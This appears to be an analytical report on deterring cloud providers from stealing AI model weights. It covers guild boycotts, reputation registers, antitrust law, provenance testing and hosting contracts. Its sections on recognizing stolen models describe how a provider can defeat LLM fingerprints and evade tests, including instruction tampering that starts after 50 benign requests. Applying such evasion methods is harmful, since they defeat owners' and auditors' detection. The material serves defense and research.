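The guild in the fourth version can therefore punish members who break a boycott, which makes the complete boycott of the third version believable again. Medieval guilds could do this because many held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a merchant expelled from the guild lost a comfortable income. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others.

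### The boycotts of Bruges

German merchants boycotted the Flemish city of Bruges three times in 80 years, with a stronger organization each time. In 1252 the city granted them trading privileges, and those in Bruges formed an association called a Kontor. Bruges repeatedly violated the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges signed a new agreement. It then respected the other foreigners' rights but ignored its promises to the Germans.

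Greif attributes the difference to how the merchants were organized. The Italian and Spanish merchants belonged to groups that could hold their members to a boycott. The Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges at the time, so it could not stop a merchant from another German town from trading there during a boycott.

The German towns acquired that power during a dispute with Norway. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, a group of towns stopped selling Norway grain, flour, vegetables and beer, and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. Norway suffered a famine and gave in. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners. This time Bruges kept the resulting agreement, and trade in Flanders grew for about fifty years.

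The third boycott followed Bruges's refusal to compensate German merchants for damage they had suffered in the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, put the Kontor under the control of its general assembly. In 1358 it declared a boycott and threatened to expel forever any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges settled with the league in 1360.

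This sequence fits the theory well. The first boycott, which could not be enforced on its members, won a promise that Bruges soon broke, while the later ones won promises that it kept for longer. But three boycotts of one city are not much evidence. Besides organizing better, the German towns had grown, so their trade was probably worth more to Bruges in 1307 than in 1280.

Genoa's boycott of Tabriz, a city on the trade route to the Persian Gulf, is a less encouraging case, because Genoa could punish boycott-breakers as well as any guild and still failed to protect its merchants. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. It enforced the ban so strictly that when a sick merchant named Tommaso Gentile took the shortest way home through Tabriz, carrying no goods, his father had to justify the trip to Genoa's board of overseas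 trade. In 1344 the ruler promised compensation and better treatment, and Genoa lifted the ban. Despite the ruler's promise, robbers killed many of the merchants who returned and took goods worth an immense sum.

### Were guilds good for trade?

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue that merchant guilds colluded with rulers at everyone else's expense and did not exist to restrain them. The ruler gave a guild the legal right to keep outsiders out of the local trade, and in return the guild gave him fixed sums, cheap loans and military help. This suited rulers because tax collectors knew more about local trade than rulers did and could keep part of the revenue. A guild also had enough capital to pay in advance.

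Dessí and Ogilvie point out that most guilds were local and that only a minority were active under foreign rulers. This counts against the claim that guilds arose from the need for security abroad. It is weaker evidence against the boycotts themselves, because a guild formed to overcharge its neighbors could also organize a boycott abroad. Greif also accepts that guilds often began for other reasons.

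Their point about rivalry between guilds is a stronger objection. Most foreign guilds operated in trading centers with half a dozen others, and they fought each other over privileges. Greif himself describes how merchants from Pisa attacked the Genoese quarter in Constantinople in 1162. Dessí and Ogilvie conclude that a ruler who mistreated one guild had little reason to expect a joint boycott, and that a boycott by the victim alone would have achieved little. The events of 1280 show that foreign merchants could sometimes act together. But afterwards Bruges went on cheating the Germans, who were least able to fight back, and the other merchants do not seem to have left again to support them.

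von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, accept that guilds helped trade but doubt that they had to punish their own members. They observe that guilds resorted to boycotts only when a city refused to pay compensation. In 1261, for example, an alliance of Flemish wool merchants agreed to stop trading with English sellers who cheated any of them and would not make amends. When von der Fehr and Harbord add a demand for compensation to the model, each merchant finds it best to join the boycott without any threat from the guild. A city that can recover all its trade by paying its victims has less reason to coax merchants back one by one. The guild must still be able to limit its membership, because otherwise too many merchants would come and trade would exceed the efficient volume.

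They also show that the case for guilds depends on how much a city saves by failing to protect a merchant. In the original model, it saves the average cost of protecting a merchant, which is 50 marks in the example, although losing that merchant reduces its trade by only 1 mark a year. If it saved only the cost of protecting the trade that the merchant adds, it would save 5 percent of 1 mark, or 0.05 marks, and lose future profits worth 0.1 marks. Bilateral reputation would then be enough to keep the city honest, and merchants would not need a guild.

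This objection matters less when a provider copies a customer's model weights. Von der Fehr and Harbord concede that the original result still holds if the city gains by seizing goods instead of saving on guards. Copying weights is closer to seizure, since a provider's gain from a stolen model depends little on how much the model's owner adds to its hosting profits. The objection applies better to a provider that skimps on security, because it may save very little by neglecting a single customer.

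### A guild of AI developers

Developers would find a boycott easier to organize than medieval merchants did. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and all of them would hear of a proven theft within hours. They are also very large customers. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). A customer of that size should be able to punish a provider by itself.

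A boycott would still strengthen the threat. The provider in the earlier example has $20 billion to lose and could gain $1 billion by secretly studying a customer's weights. If all of its profit comes equally from four developers, losing only the victim would cost it $5 billion, and the theft would be unprofitable only if the chance of discovery were above 20 percent. If all four left, a chance above 5 percent would be enough.

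At the 3 percent chance of detection in the earlier example, even a complete boycott would fail. This difficulty does not show up in the merchant model because the guild notices an abuse with a probability at least equal to the share of members abused, which would be 25 percent if one developer in four were robbed. A robbed merchant knows about the robbery, but a developer may not notice secret copying, and a boycott would not help it do so. A boycott would mainly deter thefts that are hard to hide, such as those where the thief sells access to the stolen model.

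Developers would also have to agree on what had happened. Contract violations were often ambiguous in the Middle Ages too, and the Flemish alliance of 1261 appointed one man in each member city to judge grievances. Developers have no such judge, so each would have to decide whether an accusation against its own provider was true, knowing that moving its models would be slow and expensive.

The developers' rivalry is a bigger obstacle. If a provider stole Anthropic's weights, OpenAI would face a stronger competitor in the provider but a weaker one in Anthropic, so it might see little reason to join a boycott. If it did join, it would give up computing power and perhaps delay its next model, while any developer that stayed could take over the empty machines. The provider would also have a strong reason to imitate Bruges by offering one important customer a discount or the first delivery of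 new chips. The Hansa could answer such an offer by threatening to expel Cologne from the league, but AI developers have no comparable privilege to take away from one another.

Some potential members of a boycott are also providers. Google agreed in June 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google*, 2026), and Google also hosts Anthropic's models. If Anthropic accused SpaceX of theft, Google might win some of the business that SpaceX lost, so Google's support for a boycott would be weak evidence that the accusation was true.

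### SpaceX's letter to the regulator

A developer can be a large customer and still be easy to replace. On May 29, 2026, shortly before SpaceX went public, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether the company had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. Companies usually don't have to file ordinary commercial contracts unless their business depends substantially on them. SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that the company did not depend on Anthropic in this sense. They wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage of computing for advanced AI, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Their letter, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), also relied on a clause that lets either side leave at short notice. The commission published the correspondence on July 13,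 according to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026).

SpaceX had a motive to play down its dependence on one customer, but its later dealings mostly support the claim. Four days after the letter, it signed the agreement with Google. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, put the capacity at about 110,000 chips, which makes the price about $8,400 per chip each month. Anthropic was then due to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,800 each. The two prices are not strictly comparable because the chips may be of different generations, but SpaceX did not have to offer a low price to find a second big customer.

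The claim that SpaceX could use the machines for its own models is less convincing. Rajan's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk said in May that the company might need the capacity back if computing became "super tight". But the Colossus data center had reportedly used less than half of its capacity in 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing the New York Times, reports that Musk renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August 2026. It also quotes an analyst who said that SpaceX was making substantially more money from renting out computing than from Grok. If so, SpaceX could use the chips itself after losing its tenants, but it would probably earn much less from them.

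SpaceX in effect told the regulator that Anthropic was what the merchant model calls a marginal merchant. Anthropic provides a third of SpaceX's revenue, but losing it would cost SpaceX little if another customer were ready to replace it at a similar price. Bilateral reputation can therefore fail even between a provider and its largest customer.

However, the letter is weaker evidence about a joint boycott. Few companies can rent several hundred thousand advanced chips at once, and most of those companies train leading AI models themselves. They would be the obvious replacements if only Anthropic left, but they would be unavailable if they had joined the boycott. SpaceX would then have to divide the capacity among many smaller customers, which would take longer and might bring in less revenue.

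### When a boycott would hurt

The damage from a boycott depends mainly on how long the provider's machines would stand idle. If SpaceX could gain the same $1 billion at the same 3 percent chance of discovery, only a loss above $33 billion would deter it. That is almost 11 months of Anthropic's rent at the full $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX could find new tenants within a month, the chance of discovery would have to be above 32 percent to deter it. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because idle machines use less electricity.

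A shortage of computing weakens a boycott, just as it weakens a single customer's threat. Norway gave in to the German towns because it had no other source of food. Boycotters also need another place to trade, as the Maghribi traders had when they responded to a Sicilian tariff by sending their goods to Tunisia.

The chipmaker AMD is due to supply Anthropic with a first gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2027, and about 400 megawatts from the data center company TeraWulf should follow from late 2027. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to give up SpaceX's machines first once this supply arrived. But by October Anthropic had more than doubled its monthly commitment to SpaceX, and Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted much more. New data centers will not make a boycott more threatening if demand grows as fast as capacity. A fall in demand for AI would do more to make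 a boycott threatening, though developers might then lack the money to switch providers.

The harm a boycott does to a provider also depends on the type of chip. Many companies can use Nvidia chips with the software they already have, so a provider can rent them to new customers fairly quickly. Amazon's Trainium chips have fewer potential users, and Amazon would probably struggle to replace a customer that filled a whole data center of them. Google's TPUs are also specialized, but Google could use them to train Gemini. So a boycott would do the least harm to a provider with a strong AI business of its own, which is also the kind of provider that could make the best use of stolen weights.

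### The law against joint boycotts

A developer may stop buying from a provider whenever its contract allows, but agreeing with other developers to stop is much riskier legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include group boycotts.

One of the leading Supreme Court cases involved a problem much like that of stolen weights. In the 1930s, American dress designers complained that other manufacturers copied their designs and sold the copies cheaply. They formed the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined members who supplied a banned shop. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Court ruled against the guild,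 holding that the designers had no right to join forces to suppress copying, even if copying had been illegal in every state.

The fines and audits resemble the powers that Greif's guild needs to stop its members from breaking a boycott. Developers who copied the strongest version of the medieval guild would therefore be copying an arrangement that the Supreme Court has condemned.

Courts have since become somewhat more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to condemn every group boycott automatically. Courts generally condemn a boycott automatically when companies with market power, or with control over something that competitors need, use it to disadvantage a competitor. They weigh the benefits and harms of other boycotts under the rule of reason. A boycott of Lambda or Nscale for stealing weights might survive that test. Google, Amazon,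 Microsoft and SpaceXAI compete with their customers in AI models, so a boycott of any of them by other leading developers would look much more like the kind that courts condemn automatically.

Developers would also have to keep prices out of any agreement. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as price fixing, despite the lawyers' argument that better pay would help their clients. Von der Fehr and Harbord give one reason to be suspicious of boycotts, which is that a guild that can withhold trade to punish theft can also withhold it to demand lower taxes. Similarly, developers who could jointly abandon a provider could threaten to leave unless it lowered its prices.

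A provider that won an antitrust suit could recover three times its losses. If an unlawful boycott had cost it $5 billion in profit, the developers would owe $15 billion. They could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge their plan, but a favorable answer would not stop the provider from suing.

Even public statements can lead to an antitrust suit. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit may well fail, but a planned boycott would give plaintiffs better evidence than public statements. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks,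 and such a waiver would not obviously cover a refusal to buy computing.

The safest course is for each developer to decide by itself. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company has generally been free to announce in advance when it will refuse to deal. A developer could declare that it will leave any provider proven to have stolen any customer's weights, and others could adopt similar policies without consulting it. Each would have a selfish reason to carry out its policy, because a provider that steals from one customer may steal from others. This comes close to the self-enforcing boycott of von der Fehr and Harbord, since it needs no guild or fines to enforce it. It still carries some legal risk, because a court might treat matching announcements as evidence of an agreement. It would also work only if all the developers could see convincing proof of the theft.

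## Shared records of who has cheated

Developers who decide separately whether to leave a provider need reliable information about what it has done. Economists have studied two medieval trading systems that seem to have relied on such information. In one, merchants wrote to each other about dishonest agents. In the other, traders could pay a judge to look up a trading partner's record. The studies don't discuss computing, and the merchants had a large advantage over AI developers because they could usually find out when someone had cheated them.

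### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, mainly from Tunisia and Egypt. Hundreds of their letters survive from the Cairo Geniza, the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt might ship flax to an agent in Sicily, who sold it and sent back the money. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

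Greif argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest by hiring from within their own group, telling each other who had cheated, and refusing to hire the cheats. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money, and traders as far away as Sicily stopped using him.

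Greif's model explains why merchants who had lost nothing would also shun a cheat. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent could steal 100 dinars and that a dinar next year is worth 0.9 dinars today. Each year an honest agent has a 30 percent chance of losing his job through no fault of his own. An agent who is out of work but has a good name has a 50 percent chance of finding a job at the start of each year. Let W be the agent's yearly wage above what he could earn in another trade, V the value to him of having a job, and U the value of being out of work with a good name. Then

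V = W + 0.9 × (0.7V + 0.3U)

U = 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.9U

and the second equation gives U = 0.91V. If nobody ever hires a cheat again, an agent who steals gets 100 dinars and nothing afterwards, so he stays honest as long as V is at least 100. A wage of about 12.5 dinars achieves this. If only the victim shunned him, a cheat could find another job as easily as an honest agent, and the wage would have to be about 68.5 dinars.

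A merchant who hired a known cheat would also have to pay him more than an honest agent. No other merchant would take the cheat on if he lost this job, so U is zero for him, and the merchant must pay him 37 dinars a year to keep him honest. Every merchant therefore has a selfish reason to find out who has cheated.

In hosting, the wage corresponds to the provider's profit margin. If every developer hears about every theft, a smaller margin is enough to keep providers honest. A provider that most developers already avoid is more dangerous to its remaining customers, because it has less future business to lose.

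Edwards and Ogilvie disputed Greif's account of the Maghribi traders in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They cited documents in which the traders went to Jewish or Muslim courts, threatened to do so, or drew up formal contracts. They also argued that Greif's few examples do not show the whole group acting against a cheat. In their view, the Maghribis cared about reputation much as other merchants did, and also relied on the law.

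Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, that many of these legal cases had nothing to do with long-distance trade and that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread some of the letters. He concluded from a quantitative survey of the documents that courts did little to keep overseas agents honest. A court in Cairo could rarely establish what a bale of flax had sold for in Sicily, and an agent who lost a case could move away.

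As Edwards and Ogilvie say, there is little direct evidence of collective shunning, although an effective threat would rarely have to be carried out. The dispute is mostly about the relative importance of reputation and the courts. Developers can use both, since they can share information about a provider and also sue it.

### The law merchant

Letters may be enough for a close group of traders, but in a large community it costs too much to tell everyone about every deal. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modeled a cheaper system. Their inspiration was the "law merchant", the commercial rules that merchants developed for themselves, and the Champagne fairs, which drew traders from distant regions to what is now northeastern France in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A judge at a fair could rule against a merchant who had delivered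 bad cloth, but could not seize the goods of one who had already gone home, so it is not obvious why anybody obeyed the judge.

In the model, each trader meets a new partner in every period. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Let δ be the value today of a unit of profit in the next period. Milgrom and colleagues first show that traders who all know each other's past can sustain honesty without a judge if δ is at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). When α is 3 and β is 2, δ must be at least about 0.67.

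A judge with a record can replace all that knowledge. Each deal then goes through these steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who paid the fee in step 1 can complain to the judge, at a cost C.
4. If the complaint is true and the complainant was honest, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim an amount J.
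5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records a refusal permanently, and tells anyone who asks about that trader later.

Traders always ask, and they deal honestly only with partners who have also asked and have nothing unpaid on record. If paying a judgment costs the cheat exactly J, this behavior sustains itself when Q is less than 1 and

max(α − 1, C) ≤ J ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side requires the judgment to be large enough both to take away the extra profit from cheating, α − 1, and to make complaining worth the victim's trouble. The right side is the value of all the trade a cheat would lose by refusing to pay. If α is 3, Q is 0.1, C is small and δ is 0.9, any judgment between 2 and 8.1 works. With the same α, Q and C, some judgment works as long as δ is at least 0.69, so the record does almost as well as universal knowledge.

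In the model, only traders who pay the fee to check the record keep their right to complain. They check out of self-interest, because their partners would cheat them if they couldn't complain. If the record were free, traders would leave the checking to others, and if nobody checked, being listed would not hurt a cheat. The fee also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes, and there are none if the system works. Too high a fee would use up the profits of honest trade.

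The cost of complaining and the size of the judgment have to stay within limits too. If complaining costs more than the judgment is worth, victims keep quiet and the list stays empty however much cheating goes on. If the judgment is too large, a cheat would rather go on the list than pay it, and the victim gets nothing. The list contains only traders who refused to pay, so a cheat who compensates the victim can go on trading.

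The judge is another weak point, because a dishonest one could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but they don't claim to have covered every kind of bribery and extortion.

The history behind the model is uncertain. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that doubts whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. In a 2012 article, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the courts of the counts of Champagne and other public authorities enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. This makes the fairs a poor example of order without a state, but it does not affect the model's arithmetic.

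### Victims who do not know

A developer may see no sign that its weights have been secretly copied. By contrast, a Maghribi merchant could compare the price his agent reported with what other traders wrote from the same port, and a merchant at a fair would see the bad cloth when he unpacked it.

If the victim discovers the cheating only with probability p, a cheat in the law merchant model expects to pay p × J, so J must be at least (α − 1)/p to deter it. The upper limit on J does not change. In the example above, p must be at least 2/8.1, or about 25 percent. At 3 percent, the figure used earlier for secretly studying a rival's weights, the judgment would have to be about 67, but a cheat would refuse to pay more than 8.1. A register of cheats is therefore of little use until developers have a way to detect theft.

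### Recognizing a stolen model

A developer can train its model to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. If a rival's product later gives the same answers to many such questions, it almost certainly contains a copy of the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) reports adding 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, to a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse. Many of them survived further training. A developer with several providers could give each one a version with different fingerprints. The fingerprints in an unauthorized copy would then show which provider's data center it came from, making it harder for the providers to blame each other.

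Fingerprints work much less well against a thief who expects them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues considered a malicious company that wants to hide that it is running someone else's model. They defeated all ten recent fingerprinting methods they attacked while keeping the model useful to customers. Many fingerprints depend on the model repeating a memorized answer exactly, and whoever runs the model can disrupt this by changing how it selects each word.

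A model's unusual abilities and mistakes can identify it, even if its developers didn't plan this. In 2024, a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest accused students at Stanford of passing off its image-reading model as their own. The students' model could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, even though the Chinese team had scanned and labeled the strips itself and never published the data. It also made the same mistakes as the Chinese team's model. The students withdrew their model. The Chinese team had published its weights, so the case involved false credit rather than theft from a data center, but the same kind of evidence could expose a thief.

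Other tests can detect that one model descends from another without a planted marker. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes tests that compare the weights of two models directly. The numbering of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so shuffling one model's units gives a version that training could just as easily have produced. If two models are unrelated, the original pair should be no more alike than pairs made with shuffled versions, and the chance that it is more alike than all of 999 such pairs is 1 in 1,000. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 public models. Another version still worked on deliberately disguised copies, but it doesn't give an exact probability of a false match.

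A developer usually can't inspect a rival's weights to see whether they were derived from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's responses. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. A developer that shuffled its training text at random and recorded the order can check whether the suspect model shows this pattern on the same text. An unrelated model should not, because the order was random. In tests on more than 40 modified versions of public models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

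These results come from models far smaller than those developers most want to protect, and some methods are less exact. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 600 models. They identified 80 to 90 percent of the models derived from others, but 5 to 10 percent of their accusations were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but it is too high for publicly accusing a company of theft.

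The main limitation is that someone must be able to query or examine the suspect model. Outsiders can do neither if a provider uses stolen weights only inside its own research division. The provider could study how the model is built, or have it write training material for a new model trained from random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues' tests would correctly show that the new model's weights are independent of the old ones. So the tests, like a boycott, mostly deter a provider from selling access to a stolen model.

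### Informants and logs

A whistleblower can reveal a theft that never shows up in a product. Suppose each person who knows about the theft has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. If n people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 3 percent for three people, as in the earlier example, and 18 percent for twenty. With $20 billion to lose and $1 billion to gain, the provider would find the theft unprofitable once six people knew about it, and a large research project based on stolen weights would be hard to limit to five. But the chances are not really independent, since the people involved may share both the profits and the blame.

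An informant's word doesn't always settle a dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of a Huawei model and of Alibaba's Qwen, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory denied it. Someone claiming to belong to the Huawei team then published a long anonymous account accusing the team of copying. The statistic was disputed, and outsiders could not question the informant. Qwen's weights were public, so the dispute was over credit and licensing, but a developer accusing its compute provider might end up with similarly inconclusive evidence.

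Logs of who opened which files and where data went can be much stronger evidence, if someone reads them. According to US prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes program and converted the notes to PDFs. In late 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his past network activity and found the copying.

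Google owned the logs, but a developer that suspects its compute provider may need an outside inspector to get access to the provider's logs. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a supplier's contract may not oblige it to cooperate with investigators, and that ordinary system logs may be of little help after an attack on an AI model.

### The canary campaign

In autumn 2026, security researchers caught AI providers mishandling customers' prompts (the text people send to a model), and a company that sent the providers business cut some of them off. The case did not involve model weights, but it is the closest recent example of detection, publicity and exclusion working together.

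HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, led the research and published it in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November, the team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a "canary", a web link or password-like key that existed nowhere else. Moore explains in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* that no legitimate system would use these canaries, so any attempt to use one meant that somebody had seen the prompt.

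The researchers found that intruders had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the intruder stole a couple of hundred keys to Amazon cloud accounts, tried some of them within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Some of the keys came from prompts that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which showed the researchers that the intruder was copying traffic where it first arrived.

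Besides this carelessness, the canaries exposed providers that took advantage of their access to customers' prompts. Sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered the lowest prices and switched on logging to collect customers' prompts. A Chinese AI developer, which Moore did not name, opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those whose senders had asked it not to collect or store their data. Somebody later posted one of the links in a Chinese workplace chat. The researchers had disclosed only its first eight characters, so the poster must have had access to a stored copy of the prompt.

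OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' prompts on to many competing providers, responded on November 22. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that the company removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew its "zero data retention" label, which tells customers that a provider won't store their prompts, from 125 of the services it lists, in some cases only as a precaution. It will restore the label to a service only after further checks, and it is adapting Moore's method to test providers continually.

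At least one provider lost most of its traffic. OpenRouter had been sending 40 to 75 billion tokens (word fragments) a day to Phala, a small company that specializes in private AI services, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). After November 11 it sent none. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so this was at most 0.3 percent of its own traffic. A developer with a $100 billion hosting contract would find it much harder to leave its provider.

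OpenRouter did not name the three providers it had removed, and published accounts of who they were conflict. Miller, relying on a social media post, says that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, and reports that Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily. OpenRouter links to incident reports from the same three companies that ENTER.CO names, so ENTER.CO may have confused the companies that admitted mistakes with the ones that OpenRouter removed. If so, Together AI and Novita were wrongly named as removed because they had been open about their mistakes.

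Canary keys work because a thief has to use a stolen key to profit from it, and using it alerts the owner. Running stolen weights on a private machine alerts no one. A developer could hide canary keys next to its weights to catch intruders who search the machine for passwords, but a provider that wanted only the weights would not use the keys.

A cheat can also wait until a test is over. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of 428 services that pass prompts on to AI models. Seventeen of the free services used planted Amazon keys, and in one case, tampering with the model's instructions began only after 50 normal requests.

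### What a register would need

Large developers would hear of a proven theft anyway, so a register would be most useful for collecting suspicions that prove nothing individually. Suppose that five developers use the same provider, and that each has a 10 percent chance of noticing something odd if the provider is honest and a 40 percent chance if it is stealing from all of them. A developer that put the chance of theft at 1 percent should raise its estimate to about 4 percent if it notices something odd. If it learns that exactly three of the five noticed something odd, it should raise its estimate to about 22 percent. That would justify an inspection, but hardly a public accusation.

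Suspicions and findings would therefore need separate lists, and somebody would have to hear the provider's side before moving an entry from the first list to the second. Existing public lists don't do this. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on published reports. Its entry *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) has an AI-written summary and a disclaimer that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Such a list is useful for research but too weak a basis for canceling a contract.

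An entry should also distinguish a provider that took data from one that let an intruder in, and record what the provider did afterwards. In November 2026, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, another small provider of private AI services. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) appeared within a day or so and disclosed that the intruder had downloaded account details of about 100 users and could have watched some customers' requests. If a register treated such a company like one that had concealed a breach, providers would learn to conceal breaches. The law merchant's rule of listing only those who refuse to make amends avoids this problem. But the rule suits carelessness better than deliberate theft, because a provider that stole weights may still have them after paying compensation.

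The register would have to list the tests providers passed as well as the ones they failed. Otherwise, developers couldn't tell an honest provider from one nobody had tested. The operator should not be a provider or a developer, since either could use an entry to hurt a competitor. Developers could pay for the register through a subscription that also gave them the right to file complaints, as in the model.

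US antitrust law treats information sharing more leniently than joint boycotts. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell each other about builders who abused their contracts and customers who paid late. The makers had not agreed on how to treat these customers, and each remained free to sell to them. A register of providers would be legally safest if it published facts and left each developer to decide how to respond.

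Getting developers to report thefts may be the hardest part. A developer that reports one tells its investors that a competitor has its most valuable asset, and it may still need the provider's machines. In the model's terms, its cost of complaining, C, is very high, so the payment J would have to be even higher. A register cannot make a provider pay that much, so the developer would need a contract or a court that can.

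## Contracts and trade secret law

A contract defines what a provider may do with a developer's weights and lets the developer claim damages if the provider does anything else. The damages add to the business that the provider would lose. Let B be the lost business, D the damages, and q the chance that the developer wins its case. Then

L = B + q × D.

In the earlier example of secretly studying a rival's weights, B is $20 billion, but with a 3 percent chance of discovery, L must exceed $33.3 billion to deter the theft. Damages would have to make up the $13.3 billion difference. If the developer had only an even chance of winning, the damages would have to be $26.7 billion.

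### What providers promise

Large developers negotiate their own hosting contracts and keep most of them secret, but standard terms show where the negotiations start. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), publishes its standard terms. So does CoreWeave, a specialized provider that rents out Nvidia chips, in its *Terms of Service* (2022). Meta, which trains its own AI models, signed a *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave in December 2023. That agreement shows what a large customer can obtain, although CoreWeave removed many of the figures from the public copy.

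| | AWS, standard terms | CoreWeave, standard terms | CoreWeave, contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a security breach | None in the main agreement | "Promptly and without undue delay" | Immediately, with a time limit (figure removed) |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Figures removed |
| Deletion after the customer leaves | No deadline | Within 180 days of a recovery period of up to 30 days | Deadline removed |
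| Provider's right to end the contract | At any time, on 30 days' notice | If the customer breaks the rules or pays late | Mainly for Meta's breach or insolvency |
| Who decides disputes | An arbitrator, for US customers | New York courts | New York courts |

All of these documents cover model weights, though none mentions them by name. AWS protects what a customer uploads and "any computational results" derived from it, which includes weights whether the developer trained the model on AWS's machines or elsewhere. AWS promises to use this content only as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to obey the law, and NVIDIA makes a similar promise in its cloud agreement. CoreWeave's contract with Meta is more specific. CoreWeave may not "copy, modify, [or] create derivative works of" Meta's data except as the contract or Meta's instructions allow. This clearly forbids adapting a stolen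 model, and arguably forbids using the stolen model's outputs to train a new one.

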